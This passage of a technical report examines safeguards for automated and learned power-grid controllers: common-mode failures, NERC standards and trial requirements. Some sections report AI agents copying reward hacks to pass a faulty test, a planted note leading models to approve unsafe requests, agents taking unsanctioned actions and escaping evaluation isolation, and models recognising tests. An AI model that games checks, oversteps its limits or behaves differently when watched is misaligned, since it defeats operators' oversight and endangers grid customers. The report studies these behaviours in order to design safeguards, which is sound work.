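*V*<sub>switch</sub> = *V*<sub>trip</sub> − *r*(*t*<sub>check</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub>)

where *V*<sub>trip</sub> is the voltage at which generators begin to disconnect, *t*<sub>check</sub> is the time between the monitor's checks, and *t*<sub>act</sub> is the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. With a rise of 0.5 kV per second, a check every second and four seconds to connect the reactors, the switch must come at least 2.5 kV before the generators trip. If they trip at 435 kV, the monitor has to switch by 432.5 kV.

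In Spain, this calculation would have given a dangerous answer. The Granada transformer tripped when the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV, so a monitor designed around the official limit would still have shown a margin of more than 14 kV. A correct design would need the actual relay settings and the voltages at the points where the relays measure them. Albustami and Taha developed a method that uses these data to predict which relays would trip after a disturbance. If data are missing, the method marks the plant as unresolved rather than safe. In their simulations, no plant classified as safe tripped within the period being assessed. They reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout on one of their test grids, which had 2,000 buses.

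The formula also shows why a person is often a poor fallback. If an operator needed five minutes to connect the reactors, the same rate of voltage rise would require a margin of about 150 kV, which is too large for any practical switching point.

Like Simplex, Malik's shield, described earlier, checks a learned policy with fixed software. But its fallback is to do nothing, which cannot relieve an existing overload. A Simplex design would need a fallback that could reduce the loading, such as a verified redispatch rule.

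Verifying the simple controller takes work too. Its recovery region may shrink when a reactor is out for maintenance or few conventional generators are running, so the monitor has to recalculate the region as grid conditions change. Engineers also have to prevent rapid switching between the two controllers, for example by requiring the voltage to stay well within limits for several minutes before the neural network resumes control.

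With an early switching point, the learned controller will hand over in many situations it could have managed, and it may be absent in the very emergencies its developers hoped to use it for. This matters little for a controller that mainly reduces energy losses, since it saves most of that energy in ordinary hours. For one meant to stop cascades, engineers would first have to show that it can handle conditions from which the simple controller cannot recover, where Simplex offers no protection.

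## Common-mode errors in devices, checks and models

A common-mode error is one fault or wrong assumption that makes many devices or checks fail together. A backup controller, second relay or safety gate adds little protection if it fails at the same time as what it backs up. In 2003, similar settings made zone 3 relays fail together, and in 2019, TenneT's two tie-line readings were copies of one frozen value. Inverters, wind turbines and data centres have failed together in similar ways. Recent experiments have also found shared errors among AI models, and between agents and the gates that check them.

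### The beta-factor model

If devices fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances. The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction in the 1970s, which engineers call the beta-factor model. It splits each device's failure probability *p* into two parts. A share *β* comes from causes that strike all the devices at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one device alone. For *n* devices, the chance that all fail in the same event is roughly

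*P*(all fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a disturbance reaches 100 inverters, and each has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting when it should not. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all 100 is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, which is effectively zero. If *β* is 0.1, the first term is 0.001, so all 100 disconnect together about once in 1,000 disturbances. In both cases an average of one inverter disconnects per disturbance, so an owner cannot tell the two apart from the average failure rate.

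The same arithmetic applies to checks. If two independent checks each miss 5 percent of dangerous actions, 0.25 percent will get past both. With a *β* of 0.2, about 1.2 percent will, nearly five times as many. A third check would reduce the share to about 0.01 percent if all three were independent, but only to about 1 percent with the same *β*. Adding more checks cannot reduce the share below *βp*, so to go lower, a designer has to make each check better or give the checks less in common.

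The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects every device, whereas real causes often affect only devices of one make or with one setting. *β* is also hard to estimate, because shared failures are rare and depend on conditions. A bad threshold may cause no failures for ten years and then disconnect every device that uses it, so an estimate of *β* from those ten years would be far too low.

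### Germany's 50.2 Hz threshold

Germany once required solar systems on local networks to disconnect as soon as frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This made sense when there were only a few such systems. But by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25,000 MW of solar capacity, and much of it would have disconnected at the same instant.

On the continental grid, an imbalance of about 27,000 MW shifts frequency by 1 Hz, so a surplus of 5,400 MW would raise it to about 50.2 Hz. If 9,000 MW of solar generation then disconnected, the grid would be short by 3,600 MW, which is more than the continent's 3,000 MW of fast reserves.

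In 2012, the German government ordered a retrofit of about 315,000 existing systems. It replaced the single threshold with a gradual reduction in output or with thresholds spread over a range of frequencies. If the 9,000 MW in the example had 12 evenly spaced thresholds, 750 MW would disconnect at each one, and the disconnections would stop once frequency stopped rising. The retrofit took years, but engineers had found the problem before it caused a blackout. They only needed to add up how much generation shared one setting, not find a faulty device.

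### The Blue Cut fire and a false frequency reading

Solar plants in California shared a less visible error. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines northeast of Los Angeles. Relays cleared all of them normally, but the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation after one of them. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced about 700 MW of this loss to inverters that had measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

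The short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage wave and shifted its timing. A 60 Hz wave advances 360 degrees in each sixtieth of a second. If a fault sets the wave back by 20 degrees, an inverter that measures frequency over one cycle detects an advance of only 340 degrees and calculates 60 × 340/360, or about 56.7 Hz. The inverters in California were set to trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading, before the wave could recover.

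Many inverter manufacturers had chosen such a short delay because they misread a table in a NERC standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less, and they took this as an instruction. NERC recommended clarifying that generators may trip at those frequencies if they need to protect equipment, but are not required to. Buying inverters from several companies would not have protected a plant owner against a misreading that the companies shared.

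The inverter manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed on a five-second delay for low frequency. The short circuit had lasted about 0.04 seconds, so a false reading of this kind would end long before the delay did. Another 450 MW had stopped producing because the inverters were set to pause whenever voltage fell below 90 percent of normal. That was harder to fix. One manufacturer told NERC that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

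Correcting one shared setting does not protect a fleet from errors in others, and similar losses have continued. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four in 2024, all after faults that relays had cleared correctly. In the largest, 28 solar and wind units lost a total of 1,046 MW of generation.

### Counters in wind turbines and data centres

Six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, tornadoes in South Australia damaged transmission lines, and the faults caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. The state's wind turbines could ride through a dip, but many had a preset limit on how many they would ride through in a short period. The limit protected the turbines from repeated stress, and it took a series of disturbances to expose it.

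According to AEMO's final report, nine wind farms reduced their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. More power flowed in from Victoria to replace it, protection disconnected the overloaded link, and the whole state lost its supply. AEMO had not known about the limits, and they were missing from its computer models of the grid. The turbines' settings were easy to change once people knew about them, and owners changed them soon afterwards.

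Eight years later, an incident in northern Virginia showed that data centres had counters too. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic controls at both ends of the line tried to reconnect it, as they normally do, and the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load still disconnected from the grid.

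A data centre switches to batteries during a voltage dip to keep its computers running, and many designs return to the grid within moments. But some centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this case the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

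The rule is reasonable for an individual data centre, because repeated dips may mean a worse disturbance is coming and its backup generators are ready. But the sudden loss of so much demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, although operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring the voltage down.

A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, in the same utility's area. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. The first 2,970 MW disconnected within half a minute of the fault. Voltage rose, and just over a minute later another 1,099 MW disconnected. As in Spain, each loss raised the voltage on equipment still connected.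 No relay had misoperated, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

*PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, from PJM Inside Lines, quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, as saying "we feel they are disconnecting too early." He compared this to the earlier problem with wind and solar inverters. Investigators have not yet established how much of the 2026 loss came from counters and how much from voltage settings.

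### Rules for data centres

Regulators have moved slowly compared with the growth of these losses. In January, NERC (2026) published another review, on cryptocurrency mines that drop off the grid during ordinary faults. In May, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, modelling when the centres switch to backup power, and installing recorders. Companies had to report their progress but did not have to take the actions.

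In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by the end of the year. NERC (2026) published drafts for comment in August, covering connection studies, operating data, and protection coordination. The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted them to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

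This first set of standards does not say how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must ride through. NERC expects to add that in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own rules to keep data centres connected during disturbances, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

NERC's standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In May NERC had been considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. A size limit spares small companies paperwork, but the size of a common-mode loss depends on the combined size of the sites that share a setting. Forty 45 MW sites with the same counter would all be exempt, yet together they could remove 1,800 MW, more than the grid lost in 2024.

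### Independent programmers and similar models

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people at two universities write a program from the same specification without working together, then ran all 27 programs on a million test inputs. Even the worst program failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if the failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

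Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones. Voting among several programs can still catch errors that only one of them makes, but it cannot achieve the very low failure rates calculated by multiplying the programs' separate failure probabilities.

Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A company that uses the two most accurate models as agent and checker may therefore find that they often make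 the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. For *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of their forecasts is only as good as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a *ρ* of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison may exaggerate the models' similarity, because the human range comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

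Surprise matters less for legal questions because they have fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify that model.

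None of these percentages is an estimate of *β* for grid work. A language model has much less in common with a checker that runs a power-flow calculation than with another language model, and questions with a tempting wrong option may produce unusually high agreement. But given these results, anyone who multiplies two models' error rates together has the burden of showing that the errors are independent.

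### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also acquire a common error after deployment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

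In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone broke this rule. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Testing agents alone would have badly underestimated how often they cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They apparently learned from the record how to cheat and also took it as a sign that cheating was allowed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with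 30 percent without warnings.

The spread had limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. A team that mixed models might therefore have been harder to corrupt. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

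Grid agents would face a comparable temptation if a safety gate had a flaw. One agent might discover that a gate checks each switching command separately, and get a risky sequence approved by splitting it up. If the approved commands go into a log that 40 regional agents consult, the others may copy the method. The beta-factor model would not account for this, since the chance of a shared failure would grow with every agent that read the log. Keeping rejected and suspect actions out of the shared log would be a simple precaution, but investigators would still need a separate, full record.

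### Gates that read the agent's data

TwinGridShield released unsafe commands when its recorded line ratings were too high. Qianxue Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* examines more closely what happens when a gate and an agent share wrong data. Xia simulated a local network with 26 solar plants whose output the operator had limited. An agent asks to raise the limits. Raising them increases the voltage nearby, and the gate must refuse if any voltage would exceed 105 percent of normal.

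A conventional gate uses the operator's estimate of present voltages, adds the rise that a network model predicts, and runs statistical tests for bad data. It approved only 3 percent of unsafe requests when the data was sound, but 95 percent when an attacker had corrupted the telemetry from the solar plants. Adding a 1 percent safety margin cut unsafe approvals to 22 percent, but the gate then refused every safe request in the test.

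Xia's alternative takes voltage readings from four customer meters, which send their data by a separate route. The gate approves a request only if, at each meter,

*V*<sub>meter</sub> + Δ*V*<sub>predicted</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>max</sub>

Suppose the corrupted estimate puts the voltage at 103.2 percent and the request would add 1.2 percentage points. A conventional gate calculates 104.4 percent and approves the request. If an independent meter reads 104.3 percent, the new gate calculates 105.5 percent and rejects it. If a request passes the new gate's check, the gate first applies a quarter or half of the change, then compares the result with the prediction before allowing the rest.

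This gate approved 3.1 percent of unsafe requests under the same attack. It also rejected 22 percent of safe ones, because the meters have small errors and Xia had chosen requests close to the limit. Most requests on a real network would be further from the limit, and the gate would seldom reject those. When the gate reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. With one meter it approved 19 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 11 percent of safe ones, and with sixteen the figures were 0.2 and 37 percent.

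The four independent readings were much more useful in the direct check, where they could override the other readings, than in the state estimator, where Xia combined them with many corrupted ones. At a similar rate of false rejections, a gate using the estimate approved 32 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 percent for the direct check.

A network's records can be wrong without an attack. Xia also tested ordinary mistakes, such as recording a solar plant on the wrong one of the three phases.

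| What was wrong | Unsafe requests approved by the conventional gate | Unsafe requests approved by the independent gate |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, corrupted by an attacker | 95% | 3% |
| Phase of a solar plant | 42% | 12% |
| Impedance of a local line | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage control recorded as on but switched off | 12% | 3% |
| Position of a voltage regulator | 14% | 1% |

The wrong phase was the hardest of these mistakes to catch because the list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same records as the network map. The meters were independent of the solar plants' telemetry but not of that map. An attacker who adapted to the gate raised its unsafe approvals to 20 percent.

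Xia wrongly expected language-model agents without a gate to be fooled as the conventional gate was. Three Claude models had access to the meters and consulted them in 89 to 100 percent of cases. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with corrupted telemetry broke the voltage limit, but the models were cautious and allowed only 68 to 76 percent of the extra output that was safe. A planted note claiming that verification was unnecessary also led two of the models to approve a total of three unsafe requests.

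In a further test, two models could call the independent gate as a tool. Both called it in at least 93 percent of cases. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate had approved nearly all the requests that caused them. A compulsory check prevents agents from skipping it but does not correct errors in the check itself.

The study covers one simulated network under steady conditions. Reading meters on request takes minutes, so this kind of gate suits planned changes but would be too slow to help in the last seconds before a blackout.

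### The price of diversity

An obvious answer to shared errors is to use different equipment, software and models. Spreading thresholds, as Germany did, costs little in new equipment. So does giving data centres different waiting times before they reconnect, which keeps thousands of megawatts from returning at once. Separate measurements cost more, but in Xia's test four meter readings helped more than a wider margin did.

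Using different designs is the most expensive option. A utility that buys relays from two makers needs spare parts, training and test procedures for both. The extra complexity could also lead to more incorrect settings, which are already the most common cause of misoperations. Suppose two identical relays each have a 1 percent chance of error and a *β* of 0.1. Both err about 0.11 percent of the time, and at least one errs 1.9 percent of the time. If a second design lowers *β* to 0.02 but the extra complexity doubles each relay's error rate, both err 0.08 percent of the time and at least one errs 3.9 percent of the time. Where either relay can trip the line, the second design slightly improves dependability but doubles the number of wrong trips.

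Different controllers can also work against each other. If one is set to hold voltage at 410 kV and its neighbour at 414 kV, one may repeatedly connect a reactor and the other disconnect it. One of the two schemes of 2011 set off the other even though they came from different companies and had different purposes.

An advantage of uniform equipment is that one correction can fix a mistake across the whole fleet. This advantage is greatest for software, including AI models, because a company can update it overnight. But an update can also put a new error into every agent at once, so a company with identical agents has reason to keep some of them on the previous version until the new one has been through a few real disturbances.

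## Limits on automatic authority and whether they fit learned controllers

Grid companies expect automatic devices to act wrongly now and then, so they limit in advance how much any one device can do. Regulators also require a review of the most powerful schemes before anyone switches them on. Some of these limits would work as well on a neural network or a language-model agent as on a relay. Others work only if an engineer can read the device's rule, so a company that installs a learned controller would need replacements for them.

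### How companies limit existing automation

Most automatic devices, such as relays, have one narrow purpose, so engineers can estimate how much harm a mistake would do without knowing what might cause the mistake.

Arming conditions reduce the time when a mistake is possible. The earlier scheme, for three lines each rated at 400 MW, arms only when the total flow exceeds 800 MW. If that happens for 400 hours a year, the scheme can wrongly disconnect customers in less than 5 percent of hours, and engineers can focus their studies on those hours.

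Caps limit the size of a mistake. A company can cap how many megawatts a scheme disconnects, or how fast generation control changes a generator's output. If the cap on the rate of change is *r* megawatts per minute and operators take *t* minutes to notice and stop a wrong instruction, the error cannot exceed *r* × *t*. With a cap of 10 MW per minute and a 30-minute response, the error could reach 300 MW. If the grid could absorb only 150 MW, the company would have to halve the cap or respond twice as fast.

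Two relays can reduce either wrong trips or failures to trip, but not both. Three relays can reduce both if the breaker opens when any two agree. If each relay errs independently on 1 percent of occasions, the chance that at least two err together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

for either kind of error. The company pays for a third relay, and common-mode errors remove part of the benefit.

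Operators can also block a scheme by hand, for instance during maintenance or when they doubt its settings. If they rely on the scheme to allow a larger flow, they must reduce the flow first.

Utilities report relay misoperations and their causes to NERC. One utility might see a particular design error once in ten years and treat it as bad luck, but the same error in reports from 20 utilities looks like a pattern.

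### PRC-012-2 step by step

When two remedial action schemes contributed to the San Diego blackout in 2011, North America had no enforceable standard for reviewing such schemes. FERC had called the original standards "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved a replacement, PRC-012-2. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave companies at least 36 months to prepare, so the standard took effect in January 2021, more than nine years after the blackout.

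The steps below come from NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). A reliability coordinator monitors the grids of several companies, and a planning coordinator studies how a region's grid will perform in future years.

| Step | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design and supporting studies | Owner | Before a new or functionally changed scheme enters service, or an old one retires |
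| Review the design | Reliability coordinator | Four months, or as agreed |
| Resolve every problem and obtain approval | Owner | Before the scheme enters service |
| Evaluate the scheme again | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or as agreed |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency, then carry it out | Owner | Six months for the plan |
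| Test the working scheme | Owner | Every six years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |
| Update the register of schemes | Reliability coordinator | Every year |

NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than the owner to have a stake in the scheme.

The review and the five-year evaluation both include tests for faulty components. In one test, engineers assume that one component malfunctions and the scheme acts when it should not. The grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and keep equipment and voltages within their limits. In another, engineers assume that one component fails when the grid needs the scheme. The grid must still meet the performance rules for that event.

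Suppose the three lines carry 900 MW, and a scheme disconnects 100 MW of customers if a line trips. If the scheme acts by mistake, the flow falls to a secure 800 MW, so the scheme passes the test for unwanted operation. But if a line trips and the scheme's only relay is broken, the other two lines carry 450 MW each, above their rating. The owner could add a second relay that can start the disconnection on its own. This would make unwanted operations more likely, but the grid can tolerate them. Edison's scheme at San Onofre had the opposite weakness, because an unwanted operation could have blacked out San Diego on a busy day.

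Neither test would have exposed the error in the S Line scheme, where every component worked. For such cases, the standard requires checking that each scheme does not interact harmfully with other schemes and protection systems. But a grid can change a lot in the five years between evaluations, especially where companies are connecting large batteries and data centres.

A "limited impact" scheme is one that could not contribute to a cascade or a collapse, either by acting wrongly or by failing to act. It skips the single-component tests but still needs the five-year check for interactions. NERC let existing schemes in WECC's "Local Area Protection Scheme" class start in this category, and the S Line scheme had belonged to that class in 2011. WECC's 2013 criteria for the class considered only what would happen if a scheme failed to operate, whereas the S Line scheme did its damage by operating.

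A scheme needs a new review if its logic, its actions or the conditions it monitors change, but not if only its trigger level changes. NERC gives the example of a load-shedding trigger that moves from 1,000 to 1,100 amps. This spares engineers paperwork, but a small change can matter. In the simulation of the 2011 blackout that left out the generator trips, a limit of 7,700 amps at San Onofre, instead of 8,000, would have cut San Diego off.

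### Suspending and overriding dispatch software

Dispatch and generation control run all day, so operators need ways to correct them without a formal review. Operators can take one generator off automatic control and set its output by telephone, or pause the whole program so that generators hold their last targets. Many generation-control programs also pause automatically when readings go missing or the area control error jumps implausibly. A pause works only for a short time. If demand rises by 20 MW a minute, the area is 200 MW short after ten minutes.

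Operators rarely need to switch off economic dispatch. They can change the demand forecast, lower a line's limit or hold a generator's output fixed, and the software then calculates the cheapest dispatch with that change. If the software's model still includes a line that has tripped, an operator can enter the lower limit by hand. If the results still look wrong, the operator can reject them and keep the previous targets.

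These overrides are easy to use because the software outputs a list of generators and megawatts, which an experienced operator can judge at a glance. They don't help when nobody has noticed an error. TenneT's operators could have overridden their generation control at any time in January 2019, but for most of two days they saw no reason to.

### Caps, blocking and arming on a learned controller

Caps and manual blocking carry over easily to learned controllers because they act on the controller's output. A power station's control system can reject any change faster than 10 MW per minute, whether the instruction came from a formula, a neural network or a language model.

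The cap has to sit in equipment that the agent cannot change because an agent, unlike a relay, may look for a way around its limits. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. The post also describes OpenAI models that got past the isolation controls of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and ran code on another company's systems. These were hacking tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent that plans switching would take unsanctioned actions. The tests do show that an instruction to stay within a limit is weaker than a physical or software barrier.

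The company would need to cap the total power its agents can move, as well as the amount each one can move. If forty agents limited to 50 MW each shared an error, they could together move 2,000 MW, or two-thirds of continental Europe's fast reserves.

Switching is harder to cap because the command doesn't specify an amount of power. If three identical lines together carry 800 MW, opening one moves about 267 MW onto the other two and leaves them at their full rating. A company could limit the agent to certain lines or to one operation an hour, or it could use a safety gate that predicts the resulting flows.

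Manual blocking also carries over to learned controllers if the grid can operate without them, but arming needs more thought. Autonomous-vehicle engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a vehicle-safety standard that calls for detecting when a system has left its domain and then triggering a safe fallback.

For a simple scheme, the domain may be defined by a single threshold, such as a total flow above 800 MW. A learned controller may read 200 measurements, and checking each one separately against its training range is not enough. Suppose each of three lines sometimes carried 400 MW in training, but their total never exceeded 800 MW. A reading of 390 MW on every line would pass three separate checks, although the total of 1,170 MW is far outside the training data. Software can also test for unusual combinations,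 but each added measurement creates many more of them. Giving the controller fewer measurements makes its domain easier to define but somewhat reduces its performance.

### Reviewing a rule that nobody can read

A reviewer of an ordinary scheme can read its logic and work out what it will do if the flow is 860 MW and a line opens. For a neural network, the reviewer can examine the training data, the simulator, the reward, the list of permitted actions and the test results, but none of these shows how the network will respond to a situation that wasn't tested. Most of the evidence about its behavior therefore has to come from trials.

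Changes to a learned controller are an even bigger difficulty. PRC-012-2 can exempt a new trigger level from review because everything else about the scheme stays the same. Retraining a neural network on a few extra weeks of data may alter most of its internal numbers but reverse only a few of its decisions, and no one can tell which ones by comparing the numbers. If every retraining counted as a change of logic, each review could take up to four months, and a controller retrained monthly could always have a change awaiting review. The owner could instead freeze the controller for several years, but would lose the advantage of adapting it to a changing grid.

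The vendor of a commercial language model may change the model itself. NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires utilities to track changes against a recorded baseline of their important computer systems. Ampyx Cyber warns that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering that baseline, and so bypass the utility's change process. A new data source or added feature can have the same effect. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such problems, but this one follows directly from how vendors deliver software over the internet.

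A utility could require the vendor to keep a fixed version available, and run any new version on stored cases before using it. If the new version decides differently in 1 percent of 30,000 cases, engineers could feasibly examine all 300 differences. This comparison would miss errors that both versions make.

It is also unclear which controllers would need a PRC-012-2 review. The standard covers remedial action schemes, which NERC defines as schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions and respond automatically. The definition excludes automatic generation control and automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand. A controller that learned its own conditions for acting, or an agent that carries out ten switching steps after one approval, might therefore fall outside it. Edison's scheme went unreviewed before 2011 because of a similar dispute over how to classify it.

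Reporting every wrong operation is practical when operations are rare. A scheme might act twice a year, and its owner has 120 days to analyse each case. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. Its owner would have to log them all, analyse those that preceded a disturbance and sample the rest. Correcting an error would also take longer. Engineers can fix a wrong relay setting by changing one number, but retraining a neural network to improve its handling of one case may make it perform worse on another.

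### How many failure-free trials are enough

If trials have to replace reading the rule, a company needs to know how many to run. Call each occasion when the controller has to act a demand, and let *p* be its chance of failing on one. The chance of *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, which gives

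*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free demands needed | Time at ten demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the last requirement rises to about 47,400 demands. Emergencies on one grid are far too rare to supply that many, so nearly all the trials have to be simulated. At one minute each, 30,000 simulated emergencies take three weeks on one computer or a few hours on a hundred.

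The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies, and meeting those assumptions is harder than running the trials. Thirty thousand consecutive five-minute steps cover only 104 days, perhaps one mild summer, and each step is much like the one before. If the simulator leaves out the settings at which solar plants disconnect, all 30,000 trials share the omission, and the true failure rate could be far higher than estimated. Some language models also show signs of recognising a test, so they may behave differently on a live grid.

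The trial results apply only to the version of the controller that was tested. If a vendor releases a new model every three months, the utility has to repeat the trials each time, unless it can show that the change does not affect the controller's decisions.

Existing schemes have never met this standard either. Edison's scheme had never operated before September 2011. Engineers trust a simple scheme because they can read its logic and trace what would happen if each part failed. That analysis can justify more confidence than a short record of successes. Adding a fixed safety gate or a verified fallback controller to a learned controller restores some of that confidence, because engineers can analyse the simple part and rely less on trials of the learned part.

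### Fewer small blackouts, more large ones

A controller could also do well in almost every trial and still make the grid more dangerous. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and colleagues explored how this might happen with OPA, a computer model they developed around 2000. Within each simulated day, lines fail at random or from overload, and the program adjusts generators and disconnects customers to keep flows within limits. Over simulated years, growing demand brings the grid closer to its limits. After a blackout, the model strengthens the lines involved, moving the grid away from those limits again. The simulated grid settles at a loading where blackouts of every size occur.

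A 2003 study used the model to test ways of preventing blackouts. In one test, no line could fail from overload until a minimum number of lines were overloaded at once. This represented operators who deal well with small problems but not with large ones. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but large ones became more frequent. One reason this can happen in the model is that small blackouts prompt upgrades. Without those upgrades, demand keeps growing but the lines get no stronger. Preventing small blackouts did not always make large ones more likely, because the effect depended on the preventive measure.

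One objection to the model is that its simplified power flow calculation ignores voltage, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout. Another is that it strengthens lines in response to blackouts, whereas real companies plan years ahead under the N-1 rule and often build before anything fails.

The statistical evidence is open to question too. Carreras and colleagues had observed that American blackout sizes roughly followed a power law, in which very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. They took this as a sign that real grids settle near a critical loading. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman (a different Newman) found that a power law fitted the blackout data, but they could not rule out other distributions. Jean Carlson and John Doyle had offered another explanation for such patterns, which doesn't require a grid to drift toward a critical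 point. In their theory, engineers protect a system well against the events they expect and leave it exposed to rare ones they don't. In 2013 Carreras and colleagues reported that OPA's results agreed reasonably well with the western grid's blackout history, but a model can match the sizes of past blackouts and still be wrong about what a new controller would do.

The model's most useful lesson is that a controller can prevent small blackouts while making large ones more likely, and this does not depend on a power law. Suppose a grid has 20 small blackouts a year that cost $1 million each, and a 2 percent yearly chance of a large one that costs $2 billion. The expected cost is $60 million a year. A controller reduces the small blackouts to five a year but lets operators load the lines more heavily, which doubles the chance of a large blackout. The expected cost rises to $85 million a year.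 Yet a ten-year trial has a 66 percent chance (0.96<sup>10</sup>) of including no large blackout, in which case the company would record 150 fewer small blackouts and no sign of the added danger.

A better average therefore does not prove a lower risk of collapse. A company would also have to check whether operators were using the controller to run the grid with less margin, and whether planners had postponed new lines because it was working well.

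### Current guidance and law

The most detailed official advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, is not binding. CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, and it appeared on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as those in power stations and waterworks.

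The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI systems, logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and writing contracts that let operators disable AI features. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Before buying any AI system, they say, a company should consider whether an established technology would meet its needs.

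CISA and its partners acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computer systems. Their own advice is voluntary and leaves each company to choose its own thresholds.

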